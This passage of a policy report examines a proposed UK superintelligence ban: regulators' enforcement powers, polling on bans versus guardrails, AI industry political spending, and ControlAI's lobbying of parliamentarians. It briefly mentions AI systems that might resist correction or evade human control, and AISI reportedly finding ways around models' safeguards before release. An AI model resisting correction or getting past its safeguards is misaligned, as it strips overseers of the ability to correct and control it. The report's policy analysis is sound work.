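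Enforcement would be patchy even in the first version of the case. Inspectors could enter the London office, question the researchers and make them open the model for testing, but they could not enter the building in Texas. The section 12 register covers people who supply compute in the United Kingdom, and it is unclear whether that includes a Texan company renting out chips over the internet. The home secretary could order the London company to stop, but an American parent could hand the work to engineers at home, and a British court would struggle to get weights on a Texan server destroyed.

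Google DeepMind could be in this position. ControlAI evidently expected the problem, since its draft also requires the government to seek an international ban and prepare plans for an ASI project abroad.

### Who has the skill, and who has the power

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. But AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it could not compel access in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from it until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official's reason was that "they're American companies", according to a Politico report cited in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold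 new AI models*. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded on 18 November that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it will see models before release, hear about incidents, or get a company to act when the two disagree about safety. The committee wants legislation to close these gaps. A member of the House of Lords has claimed that such a disagreement has already happened, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos even though AISI had found ways around their safeguards before launch. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records this as part of a question to a minister, so it is an allegation, and Anthropic may have fixed some of the flaws before release.

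The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and now has a longer name that includes "Super Intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Its officials were also asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) notes that Washington's broader agreement with the leading companies, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is voluntary. The Commerce Department power that took Anthropic's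 models offline came from export law and had nothing to do with testing.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, and the AI Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and restrict them on the EU market. In China, the Cyberspace Administration reviews generative AI services before they reach the public, and the state has banned other activities quickly. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt systems that developers don't offer to the public, so they don't cover the internal models that a superintelligence ban would most need to include. Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do much of China's safety testing. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's nearest equivalent to AISI, is a network of such institutes with no regulatory powers.

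| Body | Resources | Can it compel access to a model? | Can it order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £66m a year, 100+ technical staff; £120m more announced | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | "Tiny"; no permanent leader | No; companies cooperate voluntarily | No; the Commerce Department used export controls |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Yes, under the AI Act | The Commission can restrict a model on the EU market |
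| Cyberspace Administration (China) | No comparable public figure | Yes, for public services | Yes, for public services |
| AI Safety and Development Association (China) | Network of existing institutes | No | No |

Britain could pass a law giving enforcement powers to AISI, which already has the technical skill. Section 31 of ControlAI's draft would let the home secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority, and AISI would be the obvious choice. Companies now give AISI privileged access to their development methods partly because it cannot prosecute them, and under the draft the government could use whatever an inspector learned as evidence. With inspectors' powers, AISI would see models that companies now withhold, but company engineers would probably volunteer less information.

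## Public support for halting advanced AI, country by country

Legislators would have to approve the inspectors and suspension notices needed to enforce a ban, and campaigners often tell them that the public already wants one. Majorities in the United States and Britain support a ban when pollsters ask about it alone. In the United States, support falls steeply when pollsters also offer strict regulation as an option, and few voters seem to choose a candidate mainly because of AI.

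Polls on AI measure four attitudes that headlines often conflate: worry about the technology, support for regulation, support for a pause and support for a ban. People can hold one without the next. For example, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) feared most that self-driving trucks would take his job, which a superintelligence ban would not address.

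### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% chose "too quickly", 19% the right pace, 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure".

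Some people who think AI is moving too fast are not pessimistic about it. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% of its 6,594 respondents thought AI was moving too fast, while 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% were pessimistic.

The best-known poll on superintelligence itself is the one FLI released with its Statement in October 2025. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for FLI between 29 September and 5 October. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description that respondents read first, which defines superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", gives examples such as designing better AI, and mentions the enormous benefits proponents expect and the extreme risks critics warn of.

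Respondents then chose how the technology should be developed. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or wanted none ever, while only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into about 30% who said "never" and 34% who would allow development once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. A licensing rule could satisfy the 34%.

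The same respondents also gave their views on several policies one at a time. Some 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Those shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both. People who support both policies may still strongly prefer one, and separate questions don't measure that preference.

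A year later, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Voters who oppose companies building it may not support prison sentences for doing so.

The poll that came closest to testing support for an actual bill was by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, in the week after Sanders and Casar announced theirs. Common Dreams reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the plan and 25% opposed it. The question combined the bill's pause with its permanent ban, so respondents couldn't support the pause alone.

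Support for stopping AI development shrank when Quinnipiac University also offered the option of slowing it down. In its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

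### The same ban with two different rivals

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank that favours government oversight of AI, ran the clearest test of how wording affects responses. On 10–11 June 2026 it gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices, which its *AI Toplines* (2026) prints in full. One option was to make "building AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" illegal "for the time being", until more research had proved that such systems would be safe.

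The two questions described the ban in almost identical words but offered different alternatives. One alternative was no regulation, with users of AI bearing all responsibility for illegal acts. The other was "regulatory guardrails" that would require companies to build in safety measures against extreme risks, including AI that helps make bioweapons or evades human control.

| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
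|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, when the alternative is no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | 60% |
| Ban, when the alternative is guardrails | 21% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| Guardrails, when the alternative is no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% | 74% |

At least 42 of every 100 respondents therefore chose the ban in the first question but not in the second. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as a refusal to leave AI unregulated more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. A campaigner could accurately quote the first result, and an industry lobbyist the second.

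The second question is somewhat unfair to the ban because it describes guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control, and supporters of a ban dispute that anyone can build them. AIPI's ban would also stop every model more powerful than today's, which is usually called a pause. A ban on superintelligence alone might lose fewer supporters. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That figure is probably too high, because respondents saw no counterargument and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements. Support for a ban limited to superintelligence probably lies between the result of the second question and 82%.

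### Competition with China

Americans take seriously the usual argument against a ban, that China would carry on. In FLI's poll, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, even though 64% of the same sample wanted it held back. AIPI asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards and told respondents that opponents feared this would constrain American companies while adversaries like China carried on without restrictions. 55% supported the idea and 26% opposed it. When AIPI asked about a formal safety review at home without mentioning China, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it.

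That ten-point difference does not cleanly measure the effect of mentioning China, because the two questions describe different policies and the opposing argument also mentions foreign influence over American firms. Fox News mentioned China in its December 2025 question and still found 8 in 10 voters in favour of careful development, with 2 in 10 preferring rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But "careful" is an easy option to choose. None of these pollsters ran a proper test, which would ask two random halves of a sample about the same ban and mention China to only one half.

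Competing with China ranked fairly low among respondents' priorities in AP-NORC's poll. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider that competition important.

### Britain

ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 60% of British voters wanted public policy to prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, based on a YouGov poll it commissioned on 18–19 October 2023. A later YouGov poll of 2,344 adults also found 60% in favour of banning the development of "smarter-than-human" models, and 87% in favour of laws requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models,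 Poll Shows*, which summarises a TIME article.

Softer wording produces a bigger majority. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives 73% support for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence, which people who accept slow development could also support. The same poll found 71% in favour of licensing, which is weaker than a ban.

Surveys for other clients offer less evidence of public support for a ban. In December 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults for Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a study in partnership with the Minderoo Foundation. Diffusion concluded that the public was worried about AI and wanted it controlled, but was not asking for a halt. Since YouGov collected the answers in both cases, the difference probably comes from the questions and from what each client looked for. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports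 that seven in ten people are worried about AI's economic impact, and the research organisation NatCen found that 72% support laws regulating AI use, but neither result shows support for a ban.

### Comparing countries, and the problem of China

The British and American percentages aren't directly comparable because the pollsters asked different questions. The big international surveys use the same questions in every country, but these are mostly about feelings, trust and regulation. In early 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. The median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%, with about half in the United States and Italy and only 16% in South Korea. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries over the winter of 2024–25, 70% said AI needs regulation.

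These figures suggest that American voters are among the most uneasy in the world about AI, although their country has the most to lose from a ban. A South Korean government would face much less public pressure to pass one.

In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese samples are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Political scientists have measured lower support for the Chinese government when they used indirect questions that hide each person's answer than when they asked directly. These biases would have to be very large to explain the 44-point gap, so Chinese city-dwellers probably like AI products more than Americans do. But this is weak evidence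 about whether they would accept a ban on superintelligence, which nobody can yet buy.

### Why majorities have not become laws

AI rarely appears among voters' top concerns. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 likely American voters on 19–20 July, in which 28% named threats to democracy as their top issue, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare. All other issues together made up about 16%, so AI was the top issue for at most about one voter in six, and probably far fewer. In AIPI's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue.

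The incidents of summer 2026 don't seem to have changed American opinion much. Pew found in February that 63% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and AP-NORC found 64% in September, though the questions differed slightly. Quinnipiac repeated its March question and found little change, with 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Analysts at The Argument, an American political magazine, think the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. A break-in at a company most people have never heard of would not count as such an effect. Many people may also see a ban as futile, since 67% of FLI's respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI and only 23% expected anything to prevent it.

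AIPI also asked voters about a ban with local effects, on data centres in their area, again with two different alternatives. Support was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules and 38% when it was data centres with guardrails. That is a fall of a third, compared with two thirds for the ban on more powerful AI. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes both progressives and Trump voters pressing local officials to resist construction, in a movement that had so far stayed local.

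Support for AI safety measures crosses party lines, which should help a ban. Data for Progress found that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans favoured the Sanders–Casar plan. But the agreement may be weakening. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC found that about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. The use of different pollsters may account for some of that change, but President Trump had also been arguing against a slowdown between the two polls.

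Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. About 4 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would handle it better. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* predicted growing pressure on lawmakers to support new regulation. By the end of October, though, Congress had not enacted even independent safety standards, which had 86% support.

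Some legislators seem more worried about China than their voters are. When Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres in March, fellow Democrats called it "China First" and "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* (2026).

In Britain, Labour promised tougher AI laws before the 2024 election. Once in power, Prime Minister Keir Starmer favoured using AI for growth, according to the technology site BGR. Sixteen lawmakers signed a statement that accompanied the YouGov poll of 2,344 adults. Many more have since endorsed ControlAI's campaign, but the government of Starmer's successor, Burnham, still rejects a ban.

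A government under public pressure to ban superintelligence could more easily pass guardrails instead. AIPI's respondents preferred guardrails to a ban by three to one, and most people who now tell pollsters they want a ban would probably accept them. That could change if a government adopted guardrails and an AI system then caused serious harm anyway. Voters would lose faith in guardrails, and their choice would look more like the one in which the ban won 63% to 17%.

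## AI companies' economic weight and political spending

AI companies make a ban harder to pass in two ways. Governments depend on their investment, so a finance minister may oppose a ban even without being lobbied. The companies also spend on elections and lobbying. Their campaign spending had poor results in the most closely watched contests of 2026, which suggests that economic dependence is the more serious obstacle.

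### What governments would put at risk

The United States has by far the most at stake. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion, or about 1.3% of American GDP, on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States used 45% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, compared with 25% for China and 15% for Europe.

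Share prices may matter even more. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter rules on political money, puts the American AI market's revenue at about $41 billion in 2025. In September it valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Anthropic has since gone public, and its first day of trading in November valued it at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Investors pay that much because they expect far more capable systems to earn far more money. A ban on superintelligence alone could therefore lower share prices even if every current chatbot stayed on sale, and many Americans hold those shares in their pensions.

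For the other four countries, the best-known figures are pledges that governments and companies announced in 2025. Companies often spread pledges over several years, include plans they had already announced, or fail to build everything they promised.

| Country | Investment | AI companies and employers at stake |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $400bn spent by four companies in 2025 | Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta |
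| United Kingdom | £31bn pledged by American companies, £22bn of it by Microsoft | Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns |
| France | €109bn pledged at a Paris summit, much of it foreign | Mistral, valued at €11.7bn in September 2025 |
| Germany | €5.5bn pledged by Google up to 2029 | SAP and Siemens, which mostly build on other firms' models |
| China | 380bn yuan (about $53bn) pledged by Alibaba over three years | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek |

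France's pledges equal almost 4% of its annual GDP, compared with 1% for Britain and 0.1% for Germany. Britain's exposure is unusual because both the money and the main laboratory are American. A prime minister who banned ASI would have to worry about how Microsoft and Alphabet would respond, though they might do nothing, since most of their British data centres would serve ordinary customers. Germany has little frontier development to lose, and its manufacturers would worry more about losing access to other countries' models.

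A superintelligence ban would put fewer current jobs at risk than politicians sometimes imply. A British government study counted about 86,000 people working in AI companies in 2024, roughly one in 400 British workers, and few of them train frontier models. Data centres need many builders but few permanent staff, though Donald Trump defends them by pointing to jobs and taxes, according to Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections*. The hope of future growth seems to influence governments more than current jobs do. In 2023, when Mistral was a few months old and employed a few dozen people, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding EU rules for the most general AI models.

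The cost of a ban also depends on how it defines ASI. Ministers who want to reject any ban therefore have an interest in describing a broad one that covers precursors and could halt products that already earn money.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

American companies can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, campaign groups that may spend any amount on elections as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. British and German companies can't spend on elections on the same scale. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related non-profits before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center.

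The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light national regulation that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By April 2026 the network had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*).

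Meta ran its own political spending operation. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company put $65 million into four super PACs and then took back $25 million over the summer. The American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million and a Californian group returned $3 million. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them. Brockman also reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future.

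Public First, the main network on the other side, supports stronger safeguards. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave that arm $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that it spend none of the money on elections. The grants can still help fund campaigns indirectly, because paying for the group's education work frees other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

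*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by late June, groups that describe themselves as pro-safety had spent nearly $28 million on 2026 elections and pro-industry groups $22 million. These figures contradict the statement by the head of an AI safety campaign group to the investigative newsroom of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But neither camp campaigned for a superintelligence ban, so advocates of a ban had no comparable sum behind them.

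### How the races ended

The June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, drew almost all the attention. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Bores, while Public First and other pro-safety groups spent up to $19 million supporting him. He finished a close second to Micah Lasher.

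Bores's defeat was a doubtful victory for the industry, because the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, favours a moratorium on building data centres, and promised on election night not to take cues from either company. Lasher had also been the favourite and had $10 million of help from the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI rules, says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin has an obvious interest in that account, but the attack clearly made Bores famous.

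| Contest | AI-industry money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Republican primaries, March | American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent $747,000 for Chris Gober and $511,000 for Jessica Steinmann | Both won their nominations |
| New York 12th district, June | About $8m against Bores, up to $19m for | Bores lost to another supporter of AI rules |
| South Carolina Senate, November | $4.8m from two groups linked to Leading the Future, for Darline Graham | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |

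The Texas results described by The Texas Tribune (2026) suggest that the money helps in crowded primaries where most voters know little about the candidates. Gober ran in such a primary, and American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on Gober's behalf. In Illinois the same month, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent heavily in Democratic primaries and "lost often", according to Fortune (2026).

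Overall win rates look much better. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, published before the primaries had finished, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries. White's *Election results* tracker, which combines AI and cryptocurrency money, shows that donors got the outcome they wanted in 80 of 88 primaries. These win rates are weak evidence of influence because the groups mostly backed sitting members of Congress, who usually win anyway. White's totals also show that 28% of the money went to losing sides, although the donors failed outright in only four seats. The big sums went to the few races that were in doubt, where donors did much worse.

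The groups seem to have noticed this. Sledge calculates that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost in November, when Democrats won control of Congress. Democrats had used the industry's unpopularity in their campaigns. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, counts 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements on tech accountability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

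But winning the seat may not be the main aim. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal to other politicians about what happens if they push for regulation without the industry's input. Molly White, who runs the tracker, made a similar point in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). This effect is very hard to measure, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record. At least one legislator, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, was not deterred. He kept pursuing an AI transparency bill after the White House pressed for its withdrawal, criticised AI super PACs on the campaign trail, and won a June primary for the state senate.

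Leading the Future spent $8 million against the sponsor of a law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans. A serious attempt to ban superintelligence would probably draw far more spending.

### Lobbying in Washington, Brussels and London

Lobbying continues between elections, and Washington's disclosure rules make it fairly easy to track. Lobbyists there received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Filings list the subjects a client paid for but don't divide the fee among them, so the total probably includes some payment for work on other matters.

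POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six companies in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

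The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the EU's transparency register to estimate in October 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million two years before. Meta was the largest spender at about €10 million. The register doesn't separate spending on AI from spending on other subjects such as privacy and competition, and companies estimate their own figures.

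No comparable total is available for what AI companies spend on lobbying the British government. The statutory register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior officials for paying clients. It names the clients but not the fees, and it leaves out companies' own lobbyists. Departments also publish lists of ministers' meetings, usually months late, with a few words on the subject and no spending figures.

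### A bill that failed and a bill that passed

The industry does not consistently win fights over AI regulation, which suggests that money alone does not decide them. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act are a useful comparison because both concerned the most advanced models, passed their legislatures, and then depended on a governor's decision.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Rogelberg reports that Newsom feared stifling innovation and objected to the bill's broad scope.

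New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 over the objections of industry investors and trade groups. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. But before signing, Hochul negotiated lower maximum fines, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

The bills had different outcomes mainly because they demanded different things. Transparency requirements are a small burden for a big company, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had expressed support by the time Hochul signed. SB 1047 would have exposed companies to lawsuits and made them build a way to stop their own models. Timing also mattered. Newsom had signed a milder transparency law three months before Hochul acted, so New York could copy much of it and did not have to go first. Anthropic's support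 can't explain the different outcomes, since Anthropic leaned towards both bills.

Two cases can't settle how much lobbying matters, but they suggest that industry pressure works best on the strictest provisions and late in the process, when one person can still change or reject the text. A superintelligence ban goes further than SB 1047 did and would unite companies that disagreed about both bills. The first country to enact one would also have no earlier law to copy.

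### The industry's case against a ban

Few companies argue against a superintelligence ban in detail, perhaps because no such ban has come close to passing, so their case must be inferred from what they say about milder rules. A Meta spokesperson told Fox Business that regulation in California "could stifle innovation, block AI progress" and cost the state its technological lead (*Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*). Leading the Future says it accepts regulation if Congress writes it, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim more critically, as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

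The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, makes a more careful argument. Daniel Castro's *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023) sets out its general position. Regulators should judge how a system performs rather than how it was built, and write rules for particular sectors such as medicine or transport. They should also hold AI to the same standard as a person doing the same job and count the benefits that a rule would prevent. A ban on developing ASI conflicts with all of these principles. It forbids development before anyone has measured the system's performance, covers every sector, and gives up any cure or invention the system might produce.

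These principles work well for harms a regulator can observe and correct, such as a medical tool that misreads scans. The regulator withdraws the tool, and the next version is better. Advocates of a ban think a system able to resist correction could not be reliably withdrawn and improved in this way, so it would be too late to act after measuring its performance. The disagreement is about whether the first serious failure would be recoverable, and ITIF's principles depend on the assumption that it would be.

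The argument most likely to persuade a minister is the familiar one about competition with China, and Anthropic uses a version of it while asking for regulation. In its July statement, Anthropic (2026) calls the lead America and its allies have over China tenuous and asks for tighter chip export controls.

### When companies ask for restraint

Some companies ask for rules, and a few have described a slowdown. In a July statement, Anthropic said that transparency is no longer enough. It wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. This proposal is much stronger than Leading the Future's programme, but it falls short of a ban because it covers the release of particular models and companies could still develop them.

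OpenAI went further in 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that governments might jointly limit how fast frontier AI improves each year. They also proposed an international body, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect and restrict companies. Two years later Brockman was funding Leading the Future. Someone can consistently want a worldwide limit and oppose fifty different state laws, but Leading the Future did not campaign for a worldwide limit. In November 2025 OpenAI again raised the possibility of slowing down as systems approached recursive self-improvement.

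In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in Davos that a pause would be worth supporting if every other company and country joined it. Most of the companies' statements include this condition. It is partly self-serving, because it commits a company to nothing until everyone else agrees, but it also reflects two real problems that only governments can remove. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to its rivals, and competitors who agreed among themselves to hold back products could break antitrust law.

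So far governments have mostly asked for voluntary commitments. In September the heads of the largest companies signed Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that the president called "morally binding" and that leaves companies to police themselves, according to Anastasakos. A legislator who wanted to hold the companies to their past statements would do better to propose a conditional ban. Hassabis and OpenAI have already described something close to one, so OpenAI and Hassabis's company would find it awkward to oppose. A country acting alone could expect much less help from them.

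## The 2025 campaign among UK parliamentarians

Most of the organised pressure for a superintelligence ban in Britain comes from Andrea Miotti's non-profit, ControlAI. Its staff began contacting politicians late in 2024, with no connections in Parliament. By May 2026, 125 members of Britain's four legislatures had signed ControlAI's statement on AI. One of them, Alex Sobel, later introduced ControlAI's bill. Only a little more than a third of the signatories sit in the House of Commons.

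### How ControlAI recruited supporters

The campaign's main method was a private briefing of about 45 minutes. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 politicians for ControlAI by mid-May 2025. García Martínez first looked for members with a known interest in AI, but that was slow, so ControlAI wrote to others without an introduction and kept writing until they answered. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of those who agreed to meet were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. MPs have few staff and some peers have none, so many welcomed a briefing from someone other than a technology company.

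The pitch relied on other people's authority. García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because the listener will ask an unknown campaigner to prove it. Instead, the briefer hands over the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* and lets the politician find the names of Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman among the signatures. The briefer then explains in simple terms why engineers don't fully understand their own models, draws a comparison with bridges and medicines, whose makers must prove them safe before they are used, and shows some polls and newspaper cuttings. The briefer ends by asking the politician to support the campaign publicly.

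Some listeners were unimpressed. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and one parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. Others suspected technology bosses of exaggerating the danger to attract investors. ControlAI answers that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions to do the same. Their choices are good evidence that they believe their own warnings, but they could still be wrong about the danger.

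About one in three of the politicians whom García Martínez met signed. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that the rate later rose to 48.5% among those who were not already supporters. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the 125 signatories probably signed by email or before their meeting began. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest that the assessment declares.

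Constituents' letters played a smaller part. In the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti (2026) counts more than 160,000 messages to legislators in Britain and the United States combined. lgonza puts the British share at just over 10,000 emails and credits them with five to ten signatures.

### What a signature means

The statement, printed in full in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, has four sentences. The first says that "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" have called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority". The second says that specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, can "boost growth, innovation, and public services". The third makes the boldest claim, that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security". The last asks the government to keep its promise of "binding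 regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Labour made in its 2024 manifesto, so that Britain can "secure the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI".

The sentence about extinction only repeats what other people have said. Signatories put their names to the warning, but they can truthfully say that they have never judged the risk themselves. The only claims they make themselves are that superintelligence would endanger security and that the government should pass binding rules. When the Conservative peer Lord Goldsmith signed in November 2025, ControlAI (2025) described him as acknowledging the extinction threat, which is a slightly generous reading.

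A licensing system or compulsory safety tests could satisfy that request. A signature has no legal force and doesn't commit a member to vote for any bill. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Baroness Berger, a Labour peer and one of the campaign's leading figures, said success would mean serious investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place", but did not mention a ban.

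ControlAI asks other signatories to endorse stronger statements than the one for UK parliamentarians. More than 200,000 people have signed its *Sign our open statement*, which calls for rules "to prevent the development of dangerous AI models", and its newer statement for Canadian politicians calls for an outright prohibition. The milder wording probably made it easier to recruit UK parliamentarians. Even so, García Martínez recalls people predicting at the start that no legislator would sign anything so strong.

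### Who signed

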